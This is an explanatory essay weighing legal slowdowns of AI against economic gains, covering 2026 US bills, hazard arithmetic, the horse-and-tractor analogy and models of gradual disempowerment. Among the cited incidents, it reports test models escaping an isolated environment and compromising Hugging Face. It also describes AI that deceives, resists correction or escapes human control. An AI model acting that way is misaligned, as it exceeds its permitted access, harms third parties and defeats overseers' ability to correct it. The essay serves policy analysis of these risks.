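# Should automation be slowed by law for the sake of human survival? Weighing the danger against the gains

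## What is asked, and what slowing automation by law would mean

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people were paid to do. For most of two centuries the machines were engines, looms and assembly lines. The current wave comes from artificial intelligence (AI), software that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train on large amounts of data until it can write text and working computer code, and do parts of office and research work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that AI laboratories often state a larger goal of building systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. This goal is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field.

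A forced slowdown is a legal limit, tax or ban that makes firms develop AI, or use it in work, more slowly than they would choose. People who want one argue mainly that advanced AI might end humanity, and that no gain in income is worth that. Their opponents argue that a delay would mean lower incomes, worse health and more deaths, or doubt the danger, or doubt that a law in one country would reduce it. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most sweeping bill in this dispute to come from the US Congress so far. It would forbid superintelligence outright and halt work on the most advanced AI until a new regulator has written safety rules.

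### The argument and the people who reject it

Laid out in steps, the case for a forced slowdown runs like this:

1. If AI goes on advancing, it may kill everyone, or take control of the future out of human hands for good.
2. Nobody can undo such a loss.
3. The gains from automation can wait. A cure or a pay rise that comes ten years late still comes.
4. A law can slow AI in a way that makes the loss less likely.
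5. So the state should slow it.

Advocates often leave step 4 unstated. In a statement that appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compares the AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should brake and not just ease off the accelerator. A driver who brakes before a cliff is safer whatever the other drivers do, but it is far from obvious that slowing AI development would help if others kept going.

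People who see AI as the latest in a long line of machines, like the engine that replaced the horse, reject step 1. Defenders of step 1 point to the speed of recent progress. *An International Agreement* notes that within three years AI went from systems that could not hold a conversation to systems that solve hard exam questions, and warns that AI may soon automate AI research itself, which would speed up progress further. Timing matters more than the short form of the argument suggests, because if superintelligence were many decades away, a government could take the gains now and slow automation later.

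Hardly anyone disputes step 2 when the loss is extinction. Step 3 is much easier to dispute, because a cure delayed by ten years can't help a patient who dies in the fifth. The White House and parts of the industry criticize step 4, as do some people who fully accept step 1.

The word "may" in step 1 can be read in two ways. On one reading, survival outweighs any economic benefit, so any chance of extinction justifies a slowdown. A government that took this literally would have to forbid every activity with the faintest chance of ending humanity. On the more modest reading, judging a slowdown requires numerical estimates of the chance of extinction, how much a slowdown would reduce it, and what would be lost by slowing down.

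### Hazard

Calculations of this kind of danger usually express it as a hazard, which is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 1 percent a month, though nobody has measured the true figure. The chance of getting through one month safely is then 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886. That leaves about an 11 percent chance of a catastrophe within the year. (Adding the monthly chances would give 12 percent, but the later months only count if the earlier ones went well.) In general, a hazard *h* over *n* months gives a total chance of 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a month, the total chance over ten years is about 70 percent.

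The formula also shows that slowing automation does not necessarily make it safer. If a law halves the hazard to 0.5 percent a month but stretches the dangerous period from twelve months to twenty-four, the total chance of catastrophe is still 11 percent. To lower it, the law has to reduce the monthly hazard by a larger factor than it lengthens the dangerous period, for instance because researchers use the extra months to make the systems safer.

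### Three things people mean by survival

In this debate, "survival" can mean that the human species stays alive, that a person keeps a livelihood, or that people, rather than machines or the few who own them, keep control of their society. Speakers switch between these meanings, sometimes within a sentence.

An earlier Sanders bill shows this mixture. U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), introduced on 25 March as S. 4214, would stop the construction of new data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, until Congress has passed a law that protects the public from AI. *Section by Section* (2026), an outline of the bill, opens its findings with quotations from Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. He predicts that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and he compares AI to "summoning the demon". The findings then quote Dario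 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the future of entry-level office jobs and on the danger of almost unimaginable power. The predictions about jobs concern livelihoods, while the other two remarks concern a different danger. Evidence that AI will cause mass unemployment does not show that it will cause extinction.

The difference determines how much of the argument holds. Somebody who loses a job can find another or live on public support, so step 2, that nobody can undo the loss, fails for individual livelihoods. Income support or a tax on automation might solve that problem without any restrictions on AI laboratories. Extinction cannot be undone. Loss of control over society lies in between, because people have overthrown bad governments before, and it belongs with extinction only if it is permanent. Writers on the subject therefore distinguish *extinction risk*, the chance that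 everyone dies, from *existential risk*, which also includes the chance that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Some of them also fear that the loss of jobs could lead to a loss of control, as people whose work nobody needs gradually lose their say in politics.

### Slowing development and slowing use

A government can slow the development of stronger AI or the use of existing AI in offices, factories and hospitals. A measure against one may have little effect on the other.

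*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would slow only the development of AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, measured in floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a computer performs. Inspectors would check the cap by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them, and the treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Safe present applications would stay available, so an insurance company could go on replacing its claims staff with today's software.

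By contrast, a tax on each job that a company automates would protect some workers but still let laboratories train whatever they liked. It would slow laboratories only indirectly, by shrinking the sales that pay for the next system. AI systems can also be dangerous before they go on sale. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists incidents that Sanders's office cites, including one that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about AI in the workplace would not have applied to those models.

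Sanders and Casar mainly target the development of AI. At the bill's launch, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he singled out "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input. Such a law would do little for a worker whose employer already has a capable system, and a patient who hopes for a drug from a system not yet built might lose out.

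### The instruments on offer in 2026

The strongest instrument is a ban on a kind of system, and what the ban covers depends on how it defines that system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, counts as superintelligence any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. Their press release is stricter, requiring that a system *exceed* human performance in *most* domains. Software that equals an ordinary employee at many office tasks would fit the summary's definition, although no researcher would call it superintelligent. The bill would also forbid what it terms precursor characteristics, which Roll Call lists as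 the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Deception doesn't require superhuman ability, so this clause could cover systems far short of superintelligence.

The same bill would impose a temporary pause, followed by permanent licensing. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its rules in place. After that, firms would submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing one to the public. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, by the journalist Landes, identifies the two versions as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure that does not appear in the sponsors'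 one-page summary. If the report is right, the threshold is the same as the one above which the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and a tenth of the 10²⁶ in California's law on frontier AI. The European and Californian laws attach duties to models above their thresholds, whereas the pause would stop work on models above its own. Such a threshold is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it measures computation rather than ability, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations.

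Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a court-enforced end to the business, with its charter cancelled for good.

Other measures restrict the physical inputs to AI. A moratorium on new data centres, such as S. 4214, would leave existing ones running, but it would in time limit both development and use, since data centres train new models and run old ones. Local governments have already gone further than Congress. Landes, relying on a count cited by the website Tom's Hardware, says that roughly 45 data-centre measures were on local ballots in November 2026 and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. These results are weak evidence of fear of extinction, because voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A company that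 one county turns away can also build in the next. There is also an environmental case for limits, which does not depend on any danger from superintelligence. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) supports a proposed Limits to AI Act by citing the growth in power demand. The largest data centre of 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts, and some now draw up to 2.

Appeals bind nobody, but they can turn into bills, as the wording of S. 4214 shows. A March 2026 draft of the bill (Senate Legislative Counsel, 2026) quotes the open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (an OpenAI model released in 2023) for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The draft also quotes a later call, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific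 consensus that developers can build it safely.

The appeal that drew most attention in the autumn of 2026 came from inside the industry, in Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. Three lawyers, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), describe it as a call on AI companies to deliberately slow the growth of capabilities until research on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) can catch up. Neither the essay nor a similarly titled open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", has legal force.

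Sanders and Casar do not want to leave restraint to the companies. Casar objected that firms in other industries do not get to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The engineer called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

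### The opposition

President Donald Trump rejects the proposal because of the size of the gains and the rivalry with China. Common Dreams quotes his speech to the UN General Assembly in September, in which he refused to stifle something he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States is ahead. (He uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.) If he is right, the gains cannot wait, and an American law would not lower the danger because it would only hand the lead to someone else. The administration offers voluntary cooperation instead of limits. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may choose to show new models to the government before release.

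The argument from rivalry weighs against a pause in one country, but much less against a treaty with inspections. The sponsors partly concede this. Their bill would commit the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere and to use export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on either. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes the danger seriously. He praised Sanders and Casar for pressing Congress to act, but he did not support the ban and asked for a more measured approach. Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

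Market-minded critics start from the drawbacks of heavy rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, Londono (2026) calls for light-touch law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. He expects the threat of a presidential veto to push Congress that way.

The vote counts support his view. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. The Sanders and Casar bills also lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative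 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking a milder bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the roundup, which cites Politico, her version would widen the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors. It would let the government see how fast development is going but would not limit its speed.

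## The replacement of horses by engines as a comparison

Opponents of a forced slowdown often compare AI to the car. The car took work from horses, and from the grooms and carriage makers who depended on them, and hardly anyone now wishes a government had stopped it. Other writers draw a gloomier lesson because they think people are now in the horse's position. Both lessons depend partly on what happened to the horses, and popular accounts get some of that wrong.

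### The fall of the working horse

For more than a century, new machines maintained or increased the demand for horses. On the canals that spread through England after about 1750, a horse towing a barge could move about fifty times the weight it could pull in a cart. Each ton of goods needed far fewer horses, but cheap transport led people to ship far more goods, so the number of horses did not fall. The railways did destroy the coach trade that competed with them directly. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026).

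The petrol engine ended this growth, because cars, trucks and tractors could go almost anywhere a horse could. Accounts differ on how fast the horse population fell. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in his essay "Horses" (2025) that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. By another common account, the population was 70 percent below its peak by 1950 and 85 percent below by 1960.

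The second account is much closer. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the American tractor, put the peak for farm horses and mules at 26.7 million in 1918 and the number in 1960 at under 3 million. That is a fall of about 89 percent, but over 42 years. Their estimates of pulling power on American farms, in millions of horsepower, cover the dates in between:

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors | Tractors' share |
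|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the power of draft animals fell by 53 percent. Horsepower differs from a head count, but not by enough to turn a 53 percent fall into a 90 percent one. Jones is therefore about right on the size of the collapse but wrong on how long it took, at least for farms. The number of horses off farms, mostly in towns, fell faster. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million such horses in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 89 percent in fifteen years.

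Farm horses lasted longer because the early tractors could do only some of their work. The enormous machines of the 1900s could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, which the Farmall made possible in 1924. Tractor makers introduced rubber tyres in 1932 and fitted them to 95 percent of new tractors within six years, which made tractors useful for hauling as well. As late as 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, nearly 19 percent had both, and fewer than 5 percent had only tractors. Olmstead and Rhode find that most farms had stopped needing horses by the early 1940s, though a farmer looking around in 1940 might easily have concluded that horses would always have a place.

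Breeders anticipated this much sooner. They care about the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of raising one, and in real terms a grown horse in 1925 was worth less than half its 1915 value. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio of price to cost reduced the share of colts in the horse population by 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power in most years, although they still supplied most of the power in use. With fewer young horses joining the stock, the average age of working animals rose from about 9 in 1923 to over 12 in 1935.

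Horse prices also fell where tractors were rare. In the states from Kentucky down to Mississippi and Alabama, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had already halved since 1920 because northern farmers no longer wanted their animals. If labour markets work similarly, pay and the hiring of young people would fall well before total employment did, so steady employment figures would be weak evidence that automation was having no effect.

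### Owners or horses

Suppose first that people correspond to the owners who bought the engines. Feeding a farm horse for a year took about three acres of cropland. At the peak in 1915, Americans used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules, and by 1960 they needed 5 million. Farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people, and the power available on farms rose more than fourfold. A law protecting the horse in 1915 would have delayed these gains.

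The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, arguing that farmers who had once grown feed for their horses now had to buy fuel. But Olmstead and Rhode find that in 1955 tractors accounted for only about 6 percent of farmers' spending on production and living.

The tractor also left some people worse off. By 1960 it had removed work equal to about 1.7 million farm jobs, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the country had at least 956,000 fewer farms than it would have had without tractors. Steckel and White report that the number of farm workers fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the population more than tripled. Other industries absorbed these workers or their children. On this reading, a forced slowdown looks foolish, and the right policy was to allow tractors and help the people they displaced.

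The version of the comparison in which people are the horses goes back to Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for tracing how industries use one another's output. Leontief thought the first wave of machines had made human minds more valuable and raised wages, because engines took over muscle work but people had to control them. He argued that computers would take over the mental work as well. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes him writing in 1982 that human labour had always been the principal factor of production and might not keep that status.

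He explained the comparison in a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He wrote that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that people's role in production would shrink as that of horses had when tractors came. He rejected the claim that displaced workers always find another job, since nobody would say the same of horses. Lower wages could delay replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have kept some horses at work for a while. But tractors keep improving, and wages and rations can't fall below what workers and horses need to live. The falling horse prices of the 1920s fit this account well.

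People usually quote Leontief as saying that humans could go the way of horses. Edwards (2026) points out in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* that this shortens a longer sentence about the "role of humans as the most important factor of production". The original wording predicts that people will have a smaller economic role, not that they will die out.

For decades the prediction looked wrong. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 but has stayed below that level for most of the time since, and many economists came to treat the comparison as a curiosity. Jones revived it in 2025 with an argument about timing. Engines improved steadily for about two centuries, he writes, but horses lost their work quite suddenly once engines were good enough to replace them. He doubts that people will get even the two decades he says horses had. Farm horses had about four decades, which supports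 his sense of urgency somewhat less than he thinks, though the fifteen years that horses had in towns support it more.

Leontief did not want a forced slowdown, though one looks prudent at first sight if people are the horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on his testimony to Congress, he dismissed proposals to favour labour-intensive methods as "Luddite medicine" that would do more harm than the disease. He wanted shorter working hours and public income support.

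### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists often answer Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do that task than its rival would, even if it is worse than the rival at every task. The weaker producer can then specialise in that task, and both sides gain from trade.

Suppose a farmer has one horse and one tractor. In a day the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). The tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both tasks. But each acre the horse ploughs means 5 fewer ton-miles of hauling, whereas each acre the tractor ploughs means 10 fewer, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

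The farmer has 3 acres to plough and can sell any spare hauling. With the tractor alone, ploughing takes three fifths of the day and leaves time for 20 ton-miles of hauling. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor needs only two fifths of the day for the rest and has time for 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul on its own.

The principle works so far, but the horse also costs money to keep. Suppose that hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile after fuel and that the horse's upkeep is 80 cents a day. The horse adds 10 ton-miles a day, worth a dollar, so the farmer keeps it. Then other farmers buy tractors too, and the price of hauling drops to 6 cents. The horse still has its comparative advantage, but its 10 ton-miles are now worth 60 cents, so the farmer sells it. In general, with a hauling price *p* and a daily upkeep *u*, the farmer keeps the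 horse only while 10*p* is greater than *u*. He can use comparative advantage to choose the horse's job, but not to work out whether that job will cover its upkeep.

Improving the tractor can make the horse more or less valuable, and the horse does worst when the tractor improves at the work the horse was relatively good at. If the tractor can haul twice as much, 100 ton-miles a day, each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles, and the horse becomes twice as valuable as long as the price of hauling holds. If the tractor instead becomes twice as good at ploughing, each acre the horse ploughs frees only 5 ton-miles, worth 50 cents at the original price, and the horse is immediately no longer worth keeping.

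Lower living costs could in principle let the weaker producer survive. Hay became cheaper as tractors spread, which prolonged the use of horses. But a horse also needed land, shelter and care, and the Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours of animal care a year. AI may similarly make many goods cheap, but a worker whose wage buys plenty of software may still be unable to afford enough housing.

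### Will people go on earning?

Forecasts based on past automation are fairly reassuring. Edwards reports that two Goldman Sachs analysts expect AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs as firms adopt it, and to raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points at the peak. They base this partly on the historical relation between productivity gains and job losses. For most of that history, machines raised demand for workers, roughly as railways raised demand for horses. The forecast therefore assumes that AI will not replace workers as engines later replaced horses, which is the possibility Leontief raised.

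In *What About The Horses?* (2025), the writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives reasons to expect that answer to hold. He argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. By a perfect substitute he means a machine that replaces the same number of workers in every task. If one AI system does the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, people still have something to specialise in. Even college graduates and other workers are imperfect substitutes for each other. He adds that a horse cannot drive a tractor, while a person with better tools produces more.

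Tabarrok concedes that this does not guarantee good wages. People might produce more and still earn less if AI made their products so abundant that prices fell sharply. His contrast with the horse is also less sharp than he suggests. In 1915 the tractor was a poor substitute for a horse in many tasks, and engineers spent the next thirty years fixing its shortcomings. We therefore cannot infer much from the unevenness of AI's abilities today about how uneven they will remain.

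Albrecht argues that for machines to replace people as engines replaced horses, every dollar anyone spends would have to go to products made without human labour at any stage of the supply chain. When machines make some goods cheaper, people spend the savings elsewhere, and so far much of that money has gone to services, which use a lot of labour. Even heavy use of computers has not driven workers out. In the American industries that buy the most software relative to their size, labour receives 67 percent of value added, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least.

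He then calculates a lower bound on the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely. Suppose too that the remaining 15 percent of spending goes to things such as elder care, live performance and skilled trades, and that at least 30 percent of this spending pays for human work. Then the labour share is at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045,

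or 4.5 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the result is a lower bound only if the 15 percent survives, and that is the point in dispute. Albrecht's definition of collapse is also very demanding. By his standard, horses did not go the way of horses either. The United States still had 5.3 million of them in 1999, almost all for recreation, and anyone who pays for a riding lesson is buying a horse's work.

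The economist Philip Trammell examines whether spending on human work would survive in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He first makes the optimistic case stronger than most optimists do. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of goods that need a person, such as concerts, and let a consumer's wellbeing be

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

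Machine goods can contribute up to 10 units of wellbeing here and human goods at most 1, so this consumer cares little about the human touch. But the number of people is limited, while the number of machines can grow indefinitely. If *L* stays at 1 and each good's price is proportional to what one more unit of it is worth to the consumer, labour earns about 9 percent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5, and 99 percent when *K* is 10. Labour's share rises because people eventually have so many machine goods that another unit is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend nearly all their money on human goods.

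Trammell doubts that this will happen. Land, minerals and other things will also stay scarce, and people may spend the money on them instead. Spending on armies, lawsuits and advertising can grow indefinitely, since the aim is to have more than a rival. Human services also take up the customer's time. A concert takes up an evening that a listener could spend on far better machine-made entertainment, and at some point people might decline the concert even if it were free.

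Trammell's main argument is that firms keep inventing new products, whereas his formula treats machine goods as all alike, so that people tire of them. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20 percent now, although its taste is as distinctive as ever, because competitors created many other drinks. AI could similarly draw sales away from human-made goods, and could invent the new products itself. Trammell grants that people prefer to watch humans play chess, and that some such preferences may last. Albrecht, who takes the argument seriously, replies that new varieties would have to draw spending away from every human-intensive category at once. He also cites experiments in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made artwork by 44 percent and of AI-made artwork by 21 percent.

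Trammell and Albrecht disagree less than they seem to. Trammell writes that a labour share stuck below 5 percent would have much the same consequences as one of zero, and Albrecht's bound on that share is 4.5 percent. Trammell also takes no position on whether wages would fall in absolute terms.

The economist Luis Garicano gives another answer in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025). He asks what stays scarce once AI is plentiful, and concludes that AI will replace people as engines replaced horses only if three conditions hold together. AI must be able to complete tasks without any human act, there must be more computing power than tasks to use it on, and it must cost too much to create new tasks. Creating a task means turning a vague need into a job that AI can attempt and somebody can check.

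Suppose that solving a task is worth 1 and that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, so each attempt is worth 0.8 on average. If creating a task costs 0.3, firms profit from creating more until computing power runs short, and its rental price settles at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. People can then earn money by saving some of that computing power. If creating a task costs 0.8 or more, firms stop creating them. Computing power then sits idle, its price falls to zero, and everyone who knows less than the AI is out of work.

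In Garicano's model, people do much better if the law or the nature of the work requires a person at each step. All income then goes to labour if computing power is abundant. He points to radiology, where models beat doctors on some tests by 2017 and demand for radiologists later reached record levels, partly because somebody has to be liable for the result. Such rules mildly slow the use of AI but don't slow its development.

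None of these arguments establishes that people would earn a decent living. Garicano shows that wages stay above zero, but a horse's work was also still worth something when the farmer sold it. A small share of national income can still buy a lot if the economy grows enough. If labour's share fell from 60 percent to 4.5, total pay would hold steady only if the economy grew about thirteenfold. At 3 percent a year that takes almost ninety years, though an economy that had automated 85 percent of its work might grow much faster. Even if total pay held steady, a few famous performers might collect most of it.

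### What the car comparison leaves out

Like the debate about wages, the fate of the horse is mainly evidence about livelihoods, and perhaps about control, but it is poor evidence about extinction. Few horses were killed because of the tractor, at least at first. In 1940, federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. The population shrank because owners stopped breeding replacements. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and no economic model of wages implies that they would die out. To assess the risk of extinction, it is more useful to ask how AI differs from the car.

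Cars harmed a small part of the population in any year, among drivers, passengers and people in the street, and most people lived to enjoy the benefits. An AI that killed everyone would kill its owners and customers too, as well as people in countries that had no say in its development. The usual defence of a risky invention, that the winners gain more than the losers lose, would not apply because nobody would be left to gain.

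AI may also replace more kinds of work than engines did. A farm worker who lost his job to a tractor still had skills that no engine could match, and a factory or an office would pay for them. If AI comes to match people at both physical and mental work, displaced workers will have fewer other jobs to move to. A society that wants to switch off a failing system may also have nobody left who can do the work without it.

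AI may also replace workers faster than engines replaced horses. The change took four decades on American farms, about the length of a human career, which was long enough for farmers to let their horses grow old and to retire themselves. If AI replaced workers to the same extent in ten years, most of those affected would be in mid-career, and legislators would have far less time to notice a problem and pass a law. AI's rapid recent progress on exams does not establish how fast this would happen, since passing an exam is still some way from replacing a worker.

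The most important difference is that even the worst car crash left nearly everyone alive to learn from it. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, according to federal statistics. In recent years the figure has been a little over 1, a fall of about 95 percent. No regulator could have planned this in advance. People counted the dead and looked for causes, and manufacturers, road engineers and legislators responded with seat belts, safer roads, driving tests and laws against drunk driving. Tens of thousands of Americans died in most years while these lessons were being learned.

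This kind of trial and error works only if people survive the errors. It works best when the harm shows up quickly and people can trace it to a cause they can fix. Many AI failures meet these conditions. When a chatbot gives bad advice or an agent breaks into another company's computers, people can investigate and change the system. Nobody would be left to try again after human extinction, and people who had permanently lost control of AI could not use what they had learned.

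The car's history applies to automation only to the extent that smaller failures give enough warning of the largest one. If dangerous systems first fail in small and recognisable ways, developers can keep learning from those failures as carmakers did, and a pause may mainly delay the lessons. But if a system becomes uncontrollable only once it is capable enough to resist correction, its good behaviour at lower levels is little evidence that it will stay controllable. That is a reason to slow the development of stronger systems and test each one before building the next. It is not a reason to slow software that handles insurance claims, because people can correct its errors.

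People also have protections that horses lacked. In his 1979 article, Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. In the 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus reprinted, he joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have put 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture and charged the cost to the defence budget. A majority of voters can tax the owners of machines and pay everyone else an income, whatever the market wage.

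Some people also own the machines. Horses owned nothing, so all the gains from the tractor went to people. Anyone with a pension fund or shares gets part of the profits from AI, although ownership is very unequal, and people with no capital depend on wages or the state. People are also customers. As Tabarrok notes, the income that tractors created went mostly to goods that horses could not provide, whereas people can choose to spend theirs on one another's work. This helps people without capital only if those with money want what they can offer.

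People can use their votes, property and spending power to correct an unfair division of the gains, even years later. These offer much less protection against a system that escapes human control, because people would have to use them before it escaped.

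## Models and data on people losing their economic role

Votes, property and spending power protect people only while governments and firms have a reason to respect them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of this reason comes from the need for human work. They think that if AI removes that need, humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebels. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call such dangers systemic because they come from how AI spreads through society and do not require any single system to misbehave. They class mass unemployment by itself as a catastrophe from which society could recover.

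### How lost work could become lost control

Governments depend on people as workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. Firms depend on them as staff and as customers who earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more to restrain governments and firms than elections or boycotts do, since even a dictator has to keep his police loyal. Part of their evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live off income from oil or similar sources. Such governments tax their citizens little, buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and can ignore everyone else.

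Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But Norway still depends on its citizens' work, and a government that wanted to cancel an election there would need thousands of officials and police officers to cooperate. No government has ever been able to do without its people, so nobody knows how long voting rights would last under one that could. Norway suggests that strong institutions help if they are in place beforehand.

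AI may then remove the need for human workers by doing any new jobs the economy creates as well as the existing ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while important work still needed people, those people would keep their bargaining power. They might be a small group, though. The last irreplaceable engineers could stop the economy by going on strike, but that would not give shop assistants any more influence.

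Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and firms that chose to keep people in important jobs anyway would lose ground to competitors. A company whose managers check every AI decision is slower than one whose managers don't, and a country that keeps AI out of its army may fall behind a rival. People also stop training for jobs they expect to be automated, which gives employers another reason to automate them.

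Governments have stopped this kind of competition before. Factory owners who employed children could undercut those who refused, until the law banned child labor for all of them. But a law works only within a country's borders. If some countries give up the gains from AI to keep their people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. Also, the more money a limit costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, though they think these could be important while people look for something better.

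People might also notice what was happening and use the state to correct it, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state. Today's governments depend on taxpayers, but a government funded by AI firms would no longer depend on its citizens, who would rely on it for their income. The firms could also spend their profits on influencing the law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, though it eventually lost much of that fight. If this argument is right, people should secure a claim to the profits while employers and governments still need their work and taxes.

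Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for people who lose their economic role. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they no longer steer the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities. Extinction could follow from the second outcome, but the step from the first to the second is the weakest part of the argument. The AI businesses would presumably have human owners at first, and people with shares or a state income could pay for food. Absolute disempowerment would require property rights to fail or AI systems to gain control of most wealth.

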